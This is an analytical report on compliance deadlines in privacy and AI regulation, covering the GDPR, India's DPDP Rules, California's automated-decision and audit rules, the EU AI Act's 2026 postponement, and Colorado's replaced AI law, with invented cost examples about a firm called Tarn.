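The finding on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot explain it. But Apple had begun to reject apps built from commercial templates in 2017, which would also have reduced entry, so the drop there is weaker evidence of the GDPR's effect. There is also no clean comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app that handles data about people in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

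The most direct evidence comes from the study's October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The survey missed developers who had given up, and it counted developers rather than apps. Still, it suggests that the law removed some apps, probably far fewer than a third.

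### Too little time, or too strict a rule?

A longer lead time would have saved only some of these apps. The developer of an existing app faced the same choice as Tarn, except that the new rules could also reduce the app's earnings. Suppose an app would earn another 1,000 euros over its life, and the limits on targeted advertising cut that to 700. If compliance costs 900 euros in a rush and 600 at a normal pace, an extra year saves the app. If the limits cut its earnings to 500 euros instead, the developer withdraws it even with the extra year.

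Haste cannot explain why the entry of new apps stayed low, because someone who began work on an app in 2019 had no deadline to meet and could follow the new rules from the start. The content of the rules probably kept entry low. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Uncertainty may also have contributed, since 36 percent of all respondents said they lacked knowledge of the law's details. A later deadline would mostly have postponed the fall in entry.

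*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements or counting visitors. In the week after the GDPR deadline, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Small vendors lost the most, and market concentration, measured by the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17 percent.

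Concentration can rise without any vendor gaining customers. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 customers, so the concentration index is 0.38. If the smallest loses half its customers and the others lose none, the shares become 56, 33 and 11 percent and the index rises 14 percent, to 0.43. In the study, the vendors whose relative position improved were mainly those owned by Google and Facebook.

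By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared. If the rules had made vendors permanently less useful, the drop would have lasted longer, so much of it looks like a reaction to the deadline. Some websites may have switched off vendors they had not yet checked and switched them back on afterwards. Others may have waited to see whether anyone would enforce the law, and relaxed when little happened. The effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely, which gives the second explanation some support. More lead time would have helped websites with unfinished checks, but not those waiting to see whether the law would be enforced.

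The study can't show whether visitors' privacy improved, because it counted the vendors on a page but didn't measure how much data each one collected. The law's worldwide reach also left few websites unaffected enough to serve as a control.

In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in new technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the deadline. They found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal. The data ended in September 2018, about four months after the deadline, so delayed deals would look the same as cancelled ones. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison would also count it twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

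Investors had known the application date for two years. If they had objected only to the content of the rules, much of the effect would probably have come earlier, since a firm that raised money in 2017 would spend most of its life under the GDPR. A drop after the deadline suggests that many investors were unsure how strictly the authorities would apply the law. Earlier guidance might have reduced that uncertainty, but extending the transition by a year without guidance would not have.

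### India's three stages

India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act on 11 August 2023, but the Act had no practical effect for more than two years. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act left its timetable to later rules. The government received 6,915 comments on a draft of these rules, according to the Press Information Bureau, and published the final version in November 2025.

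India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Rules take effect in three stages. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, applied at once. After twelve months, companies can register as consent managers, through which people can give, check and withdraw consent to the use of their data. According to The Week's *DPDP Rules Centre mulls compressing timeline* (2025), the main duties apply after eighteen months and cover consent notices, security measures, reports of data breaches and people's rights over their data. Most accounts give the dates as 13 November 2025, 13 November 2026 and 13 May 2027, but the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas puts each a day later.

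The law sets a separate start date for each group of duties. The order makes sense in principle, since consent managers need a regulator to register them and firms may want to use their services. But the first stage is still incomplete. The ministry in charge of the law invited applications for the Board's chair and four other seats only in May 2026. It had not completed the appointments by 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Consent manager registration had opened the day before. In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asks whether the Board is as ready as the companies that want to register.

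### The attempt to cut eighteen months to twelve

Within days of publishing the rules, the Indian government said it wanted to speed them up. When asked why big technology companies had been given as long as start-ups, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said the government was already pressing them on this point. He said they had systems for complying with such laws elsewhere, and asked "why can't you replicate" them in India. *Tech companies may be able to meet shorter DPDP window* (Gupta, 2025) reported that several companies told the Financial Express they could manage a slightly tighter schedule.

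In January 2026 the ministry formally proposed to firms including Meta, Google and Apple that "Data Fiduciaries" should have 12 months to comply instead of 18, in an email quoted by Storyboard18. The Act uses that term for organisations that decide how to use personal data. The newspaper Business Standard understood that the cut would apply only to "significant" Data Fiduciaries, which the government designates by size and the scale of their data use, and which have extra duties. An unnamed executive told the paper that the shorter deadline would be very difficult for any firm in India.

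The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, read the proposal as covering firms of every size and called it a high-risk move that small firms could not afford. It also pointed out that the government had not yet said which firms would count as significant or which countries it would bar from receiving data. That made it hard for firms to prepare, since they didn't know which duties would apply to them.

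Several of the fastest changes on Takshashila's list of proposals would mainly have served the state, which weakens the minister's argument that urgency would protect people sooner. The rule that lets the government demand information from firms would have applied immediately, as would exemptions that can cover state agencies. A duty to keep data so that the government can obtain it would have applied after three months.

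The argument about multinationals is partly right. A company that complies with the GDPR has already had to find out what personal data it holds, where it keeps it and who can see it. *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) describes how Indian banks now have to search databases, emails, laptops and suppliers' systems for customer data. But other parts of the Indian law have no ready European model. Firms generally need a parent's verifiable consent to use the data of anyone under 18. They must tell every affected person about a breach, however minor, whereas the GDPR requires this only when the risk is high. They must also keep certain data and logs for at least a year. The argument therefore supports, at most, an earlier date for large international firms to meet the duties that the two laws share.

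The ministry had not adopted the cut by August 2026, and by then firms were hoping for more time. According to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, told a meeting of start-ups on 14 August that the published dates would hold and that the ministry was not considering an extension. In late November Mohan still gave May 2027 as the date for full enforcement. A year of talk about moving the date earlier or later may have made it harder for firms to plan, although the date never changed.

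Some large firms are working to finish early. State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, has bought the necessary software and hardware and aims to comply by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). Banks have a strong reason to hurry because the top fine is 2.5 billion rupees, more than four times the total the central bank collected from its 353 penalty cases in the 2025 financial year.

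The law's content is less settled than its deadline. In October 2026, about seven months before the deadline, the government issued an order to clarify the rules on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). The Supreme Court is also considering whether the Act's broad exemptions for the state are constitutional. Later in October, an association of 21 news organisations brought its own challenge, and Vaishnaw said the government was open to amending the Act, according to Kumar (2026) in *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*.

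The government can also relax the law without going back to parliament. Anandan (2026) notes in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* that for five years it may disapply any provision. This power leaves the deadline open to lobbying, as the American airbag rule was.

### California's automated decisions and audits

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) completed its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in September 2025, nearly five years after the state's voters called for such rules in November 2020. The law firm White & Case attributes the long implementation period to the large increase in what businesses have to do.

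The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 for large and small firms alike, giving them about 15 months to prepare. They cover businesses that use software to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant. These businesses must tell people about the software beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Colorado repealed its own law on such decisions before it took effect.

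California staged its deadlines for cybersecurity audits by revenue. The dates below come from CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), and the law firm Skadden (2025) adds which year's revenue counts.

| Annual revenue | Year that counts | First audit certificate due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2026 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2027 | 1 April 2029 |
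| Under $50 million | 2028 | 1 April 2030 |

The duty does not apply to most very small firms. One main test covers businesses with revenue above about $25 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 people or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 people, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Read literally, the schedule also has a gap, because a firm whose revenue grows from $90 million in 2026 to $120 million in 2027 fits none of the three rows. Presumably, only the general yearly duty that follows will cover it.

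Morrison Foerster notes that the earliest audit covers the period from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028. A large company therefore has about 30 months to submit its certificate but only 15 before the audit period begins. If it waits until early 2028 to improve its security, the auditor will still report on the weaker systems it had in 2027.

The deadlines for risk assessments are similarly split. Businesses had to begin complying on 1 January 2026, barely three months after the rules were complete, but do not have to send the agency a summary until April 2028. This gives firms time to learn how to do the assessments before anyone inspects the results. It also means the agency may not notice for two years if a firm has done nothing.

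### How the three timetables compare

| | GDPR | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final rules to main duties | 25 months | 18 months | 15 months for automated decisions, 30 to 54 for audit certificates |
| From the original law to main duties | 25 months | 45 months | About 74 months for automated decisions |
| Later dates for smaller firms | No | No | For audits only |
| Timing of detailed guidance | Final consent guidelines 45 days before the deadline | Rules at the start, a clarifying order about 7 months before the deadline | Detailed rules at the start |

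The GDPR gave firms the longest notice of its main duties after the text was final, but the text was general, and the authorities filled in important details near the end of the transition period. India and California wrote their detailed rules before starting their transition periods. A Californian employer with 15 months and a complete set of rules may have had more useful time than a European app developer who had 25 months but final guidance on consent for only the last 45 days. However, people in India and California waited years for any protection while officials drafted the rules.

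Firms in California can't count on extra time simply because the regulator issues its rules late. When the CPPA missed a 2022 deadline for an earlier set of privacy rules, the state's Chamber of Commerce argued that firms should get a full year between final rules and enforcement. A trial court agreed in 2023, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2024.

Staging deadlines by company size would have helped small European firms, which had to interpret the same vague text as Google on the same day. But revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a firm can do with personal data. A health app with $40 million in revenue may hold intimate details about a million people, yet California doesn't require its first audit certificate until 2030. A timetable based on the amount and sensitivity of the data would match the risk better, although firms could more easily dispute which group they belonged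 to.

None of these laws raises its requirements by fixed steps. The GDPR comes closest, with its duty to take account of the state of the art in security, and California's yearly audits may push firms to keep improving. It is too early to say whether India's and California's deadlines will work better than Europe's. Both governments have avoided leaving the most important details until the last weeks, but India could still reach May 2027 with a regulator that has barely begun work.

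## Why did the EU postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems?

Unlike India and California, the EU began the compliance period for its AI Act before the detailed rules existed. It left the technical detail to standards committees, which were supposed to finish well before firms had to comply but did not. In July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have applied, an amendment postponed them by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

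### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in four main steps. The bans came first, after six months, and cover practices such as social scoring and collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A firm can comply with the bans simply by stopping these practices.

The duties for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, on which other firms build products, started after twelve months. They were not enforced for the first year, because the article on fines for the models' providers did not yet apply. The rules on national authorities and on the bodies that assess products also started after twelve months, which should have given those authorities and bodies a year to prepare for the high-risk duties.

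Most other rules, including those for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, were due after 24 months. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and, as in Tarn's case, assessing creditworthiness. Rules for AI tied to the safety of products under Annex I, such as medical devices, were due after 36 months. The extra year is reasonable because the makers of these products already follow other EU safety laws and must fit the AI duties into them.

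The table compares the original dates with those now in force. It draws on the European Parliament's timeline and the European Union's amending regulation.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 6 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 12 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 24 |
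| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 28, was 24 |
| Bans added in 2026 | None | 2 December 2026 | 28 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40, was 24 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48, was 36 |

Counted from the Act's adoption on 13 June 2024, each lead time is about seven weeks longer.

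### Why firms waited for standards

The invented loan law allows Tarn's tool no more than 8 errors in 100. The real Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so if Tarn tests its tool and finds 7 errors in 100, it still doesn't know whether it complies.

Researchers can't easily supply the number either. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) finds many ways to measure bias, robustness and accuracy but no agreement on what score is good enough in a given setting. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading the same article of the Act will think about obligations and the state of the art, so neither can easily check the other's work.

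A **harmonised standard** is meant to bridge this gap. It is a European technical standard that turns a general legal duty into steps a firm can follow and an inspector can check. The European Commission first asks one or more of Europe's standards organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standard. Their committees write it and the Commission reviews it, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

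Only then is a firm that follows the standard legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Firms may comply in another way, but then they have to show that their method is good enough.

The presumption is especially useful to firms like Tarn. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The maker of a loan tool checks its own product, so without a standard it has no benchmark to test against and no outside assessor's opinion to rely on.

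Suppose compliance costs Tarn 400,000 euros at a normal pace. If Tarn starts before the standard exists, it has a 50 percent chance of misreading the law and having to spend another 250,000 euros on changes, which makes its expected cost 525,000. If it waits and the standard arrives on time, it pays 400,000. If the standard is late, it must rush and pay 600,000. If p is the chance of a late standard, the expected cost of waiting is 400,000 + 200,000p, which is less than 525,000 when p is below 62.5 percent.

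All these figures are invented, but they show why a careful firm might do nothing for a while and when it should stop waiting. After two missed deadlines, a firm could reasonably have put the chance of a late standard above 62.5 percent, unless it also expected the EU to move the date.

### How the preparations fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. If they had met that deadline, firms would have had about 15 months to apply the standards before August 2026. After they missed it, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

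The schedule was tight from the start. In May 2023 lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the committees began their work from a text that could still change. The final version appeared on 12 July 2024, about nine months before the first deadline.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a firm uses to design, check and maintain its AI systems. The two organisations approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and had published it by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

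The standard was approved 37 months after the Commission's request and 23 months after the Act's text was final. It was cited in the Official Journal ten weeks after the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start. If 23 months is typical for a standard of this kind, a 24-month lead time left firms almost no time to use one.

EN 18286 is also only part of what firms need. It helps Tarn organise its work but doesn't specify how accurate a loan tool must be. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026.

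The Commission was late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission delayed them to work through comments, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A draft was out by mid-June, when the Irish law firm Arthur Cox described it in *EU AI Act* (2026). When that article appeared, the original deadline for the high-risk rules was less than seven weeks away, and firms with borderline products had only a draft from which to work out whether the duties covered them.

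Several national governments were also behind. By early 2026 they had not named the bodies that would enforce the Act, although the rules on national authorities had applied since August 2025. Firms in those countries had no authority to ask for advice. But a missing authority is a weaker reason for delay than a missing standard, because a firm can build a compliant product before anyone is ready to inspect it.

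### The Commission's conditional start

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of the missing support, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would let the Commission declare that enough support was available. The duties would apply six months after that declaration for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.

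Support could mean harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The proposal also set backstop dates, when the duties would apply even if the support was not ready.

The table shows how this would have worked for several possible dates of the Commission's decision.

| Date of decision | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
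|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the EU's governments dropped the condition and turned the two backstops into the start dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the governments approved the text on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). They signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. If it had entered into force a week later, the Annex III duties would have applied from 2 August, when no harmonised standard had legal effect.

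### Fixed or conditional dates?

Since the fixed dates match the backstops in the Commission's plan, the lawmakers' choice could only make the duties start later than under that plan. The public probably lost little by it. Only one standard had been cited by October 2026, so the Commission could hardly have declared the standards ready in the following months. It could have relied on its own guidelines instead, but those were late too.

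The fixed dates gave firms certainty. Under the conditional plan, Tarn might have learned in December 2026 that it had to comply by June 2027, so it would have had to prepare for that deadline or gamble that the decision would come later. Under the fixed dates, it knew in July 2026 that it had 16 months.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had questioned in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty.

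The condition would also have given power to those who controlled whether it was met. Firms that wanted more time could have lobbied the Commission to find the available support inadequate. Company experts also help write the standards, and some of their employers might have earned more by delaying a standard than by helping to finish it. The backstop dates would have limited how long firms could benefit from such delays.

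The best argument for tying the start date to the standards is that firms can use lead time only once they know what to build. If the standard on accuracy came out in July 2027, Tarn would have about five months to apply it before 2 December. The Commission's plan had the same weakness, because its backstop fell on the same day. Only a condition without a backstop would have guaranteed firms enough time after the last standard, but it would also have allowed a slow committee to postpone the law for years.

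A more useful compromise might have applied the condition to each duty separately. Firms could have started keeping records and managing risks on the original date, while duties that depend on a technical threshold began only once a standard was available. The EDPB and EDPS suggested something similar when they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some obligations, such as transparency. Lawmakers instead postponed nearly all the high-risk duties together.

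Lawmakers can also postpone fixed dates, as they did with the August 2026 date. The European Union's regulation directs the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but sets no new deadline for the missing standards and no consequence if they are late again.

Some of the promised guidance will be late even if the Commission keeps to its schedule. Firms must monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties apply, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Three months is longer than the 45 days firms had with the final GDPR guidance on consent, but it is still little time for a firm whose product cannot yet record the right information.

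Assessors of regulated products have a similar timing problem. Bodies already approved under other product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This should help manufacturers who want an early certificate. But the power expires in late January 2028, six months before the Annex I duties begin. An assessor that has not qualified under the AI Act by then would have to stop assessing high-risk AI just as demand is likely to peak.

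### What the amendment kept and changed

The first bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. Most of the remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned.

Firms whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The amendment gave systems already on the market four more months to comply, until 2 December 2026, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. Systems launched after 2 August had to comply from the start. A short delay seems reasonable here, because adding a marker to an existing system takes engineering work but does not depend on a missing accuracy threshold.

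The new bans on nudification apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material, which took effect on the same day, also set a rising standard for general image generators. Their safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. As with security under the GDPR, a filter that is good enough in 2026 may not be in 2029, although the wording of the law stays the same.

Other changes reduced the Act's requirements. All small and medium-sized firms may now set up a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest. Firms must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI from the high-risk category, such as software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient.

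Under the amendment, most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers will have one main safety law to follow instead of two. However, they again depend on the Commission to finish a text in time, and they can't yet read the requirements they will have to meet.

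Lawmakers rejected one of the Commission's bigger proposed cuts. A provider may decide its system is not high-risk even though it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, for example because the system only does a minor preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register their systems in a public database. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would tempt firms to claim the exemption without careful analysis. The final law keeps the requirement but reduces the information providers must submit.

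### Systems sold before the deadline

The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, and the postponement also moved that date later. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out in January 2026 that more systems would be exempt as a result. They had already objected to an exemption for existing systems in 2021, when the Act was still a draft.

The postponement exempts some products for far longer than 16 months. A loan tool that Tarn launched in spring 2027 would have had to comply before its first sale under the original timetable, but under the new one it is exempt for as long as Tarn leaves its design essentially unchanged.

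The amendment delayed the duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) by one year, to 2 August 2028, but moved the cut-off for exemption by two years. The original law exempted systems marketed before 2 August 2026, a year before the Annex I duties were to start. A device launched in early 2027 would therefore have missed the exemption even though the duties had not yet begun. The amendment closed this odd gap in manufacturers' favour by tying the cut-off to the date the duties start.

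As with other grandfathering, firms gain by launching before the deadline and then putting off large improvements. Suppose full compliance would cost Tarn 400,000 euros, and each yearly redesign of its tool would bring in 150,000 euros of extra profit. Before the deadline, Tarn would release each redesign as soon as it was ready. After the deadline, the first redesign would end the exemption and leave Tarn 250,000 euros worse off. Tarn would do better to release three redesigns together, because they would bring in 450,000 euros, more than the cost of compliance. Applicants would then wait two more years for the first improvement.

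The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as a significant change. If retraining the tool on data from recent borrowers counts, few AI products will stay exempt for long. If it doesn't, Tarn could keep its tool fairly current without ever complying. The Commission has promised guidelines on the related concept of a substantial modification.

Systems intended for public authorities gain less from an early launch, because the amendment did not change their final compliance date of 2 August 2030. One launched just before the Annex III deadline is now exempt for at most 32 months, compared with 48 under the original timetable.

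### Was the postponement justified?

The Commission presented the postponement as a practical fix that would leave the requirements and the range of systems covered unchanged. It argued that firms would otherwise pay much more to comply. It estimated that the whole proposal, including changes unrelated to the dates, would save between 297.2 and 433.2 million euros.

The Commission offered no comparable figure for the harm that people might suffer during the delay. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements would stay the same, but that reasoning holds only once they apply. A duty that starts in December 2027 does not help someone whom a biased hiring tool rejects earlier that year. Laws against discrimination and misuse of data still protect people in the meantime, but the Commission itself describes existing legislation as insufficient for the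 specific problems of AI.

The Commission also skipped a formal impact assessment, on the ground that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared." This is hard to accept, because it could at least have compared a conditional date with a fixed one, and lawmakers later chose differently from what it had proposed. It could also have compared postponing all the duties with postponing only those that needed standards.

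Businesses had asked for relief. The Commission received 718 responses to its first round of consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a later call for evidence. It reported broad agreement that some digital rules should be simpler to apply and that compliance costs deserved more attention. Some respondents were not companies, and the consultations covered more than the AI Act, so the response counts can't be used to estimate how many firms wanted this delay, though European banks did welcome it.

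The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective" and partly outside the Commission's control. But they worried about people's rights while AI was changing so quickly, and asked everyone involved to keep any delay as short as possible.

By July 2026, industry found the EU's wider effort to loosen its digital rules too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The rights groups' complaint about the AI Act is strongest where the delay lets more systems qualify for the exemption for existing systems, because the protection lost there may never be restored.

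Other critics think the Act itself requires too much of firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has mainly gained time and missed a chance to fix excessive demands on high-risk systems.

This is fair for a product like Tarn's, which will face largely the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, but less fair for machinery, where the amendment replaced one set of rules with another, or for software that the new definition takes out of the high-risk category. If the problem was a lack of standards, the extra 16 months may be enough to produce them, and the first arrived within three months of the amendment. If the requirements themselves are too demanding, as Raposo believes, firms will have the same complaint when the new deadline comes.

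The EU had strong reasons to postpone the August 2026 date, since firms had neither standards nor final guidance on which products the duties covered. Delaying nearly every high-risk duty by the same amount was harder to justify, because Tarn could have kept records of its tool's decisions and told banks about its known weaknesses before a committee agreed on an acceptable error rate.

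## What happens when the deadline comes and firms are not ready?

When firms were not ready for the EU's high-risk AI rules, the EU postponed the rules for everyone. Colorado also postponed its AI law, then replaced it before it took effect. South Korea applied its AI law on time but is mostly not fining anyone yet. For medical devices, the EU gave extra time only to manufacturers that had applied for certification by a set date. These choices also affect later laws, because firms see what happens when others miss a deadline and decide how seriously to take the next one.

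### The bet on delay

A firm may put off preparing because it thinks the government will drop the law. Suppose preparing would cost Tarn 100,000 euros if it starts now and 160,000 if it waits and has to rush, but nothing if it waits and the government repeals the law first. If the chance of repeal is p, the expected cost of waiting is 160,000 × (1 − p) euros, which is less than 100,000 when p is above 37.5 percent.

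Legislatures rarely repeal a law before it applies, so on these terms most firms should prepare. But Tarn may hope for a postponement, which would let it do the work at a normal pace for 100,000 euros. If d is the chance that the law is postponed, given that it isn't repealed, the expected cost of waiting is (1 − p) × (160,000 − 60,000d) euros.

| Chance of a postponement if the law survives | Waiting pays if the chance of repeal is above |
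|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 23.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the deadline is postponed, Tarn pays 100,000 euros whether it prepares now or waits, and waiting carries no penalty. So if Tarn is sure the deadline will be postponed, even a tiny chance of repeal makes waiting worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out what Tarn might gain by being ready early, such as orders from cautious banks. It also assumes that a repeal makes all the preparation worthless, but some of that work, such as measuring how often the tool is wrong, would still have some value.

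### Colorado: a new date, then a new law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It mainly aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", where an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Firms had reason to doubt the law from the start. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it and said the legislature should amend it.

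The main duties were to apply from 1 February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to 30 June. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a law that repealed the first one and replaced it with a narrower one, which applies from 1 January 2027.

The biggest change is that firms no longer have a specific duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) adds that the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and some detailed disclosures to consumers. Under the old law, a bank using Tarn's tool would have needed a risk-management programme and would have had to assess the tool for possible discrimination.

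Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires Tarn to tell banks what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and when they should not use it. A bank must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If the tool materially influences a refusal, the bank must, within 30 days, explain the tool's role and tell the applicant how to correct wrong data and request a human review. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and must not simply accept the tool's output. The bank only has to offer this review as far as is "commercially reasonable."

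The new law therefore relies mostly on explaining and correcting bad decisions, while the old one tried harder to prevent them. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an applicant who never suspects discrimination is unlikely to use it. The new law reaches further than the old one in one respect. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, it also protects people who live outside Colorado if a Colorado business assesses them for an opportunity in the state.

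### What part did the xAI lawsuit play?

Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI discrimination law in federal court in April 2026, partly on free speech grounds. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law would distort the output of AI models and force developers to discriminate, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

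Davis Wright Tremaine lists the lawsuit and heavy industry pressure among the reasons for the rewrite. But the lawsuit can't have started the process, because Polis had already set up a working group to revise the law and released draft wording for a replacement in March, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The lawsuit may have helped the replacement get through the legislature.

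Its effect on enforcement is clearer. On 27 April the court approved a deal between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, the only official who can enforce the law. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI has yet to file that motion. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes the new law.

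Lawyers disagree about when xAI has to file. The order gives it 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" for the old law or a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the signing of the new law and got a deadline of 11 June 2026. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* count from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which seems closer to the order's wording.

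On that reading, the new law could apply for months before anyone can enforce it. If Weiser adopted the final rules on 18 December 2026, xAI would have until 15 January 2027 to file. If the court ruled on 17 March, Weiser could not act on any violation before 1 April.

Read literally, the order permanently protects those violations from enforcement, because the protection depends on when a violation happened. The order also isn't limited to xAI, although Jenner & Block describes the deal as a promise not to enforce the law against that company. If other firms can rely on the order too, xAI's lawsuit paused enforcement for every business in Colorado.

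The replacement may also have weakened xAI's case. The National Law Review notes that many of xAI's claims concerned the discrimination duties that Colorado has now dropped. If xAI decides not to file its motion, the order sets no end date for the protection, so Weiser would presumably have to ask the court to lift it.

### Twelve more months, or no more concessions?

Colorado Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules on the notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows how tight the schedule is. The office collected informal comments until 13 July and published a first draft on 11 August. The revised draft was planned for 23 September at the latest but came out on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan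 (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date, the same day that California's rules on automated decisions take effect. Firms in California have had their final rules since September 2025.

Businesses asked for more time at the October hearing. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) proposed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the duties begin no earlier than twelve months after the final version of the rules. Alternatively, Crenshaw suggested, the state could offer a grace period or at least stage the dates, starting with the most important duties, such as human review.

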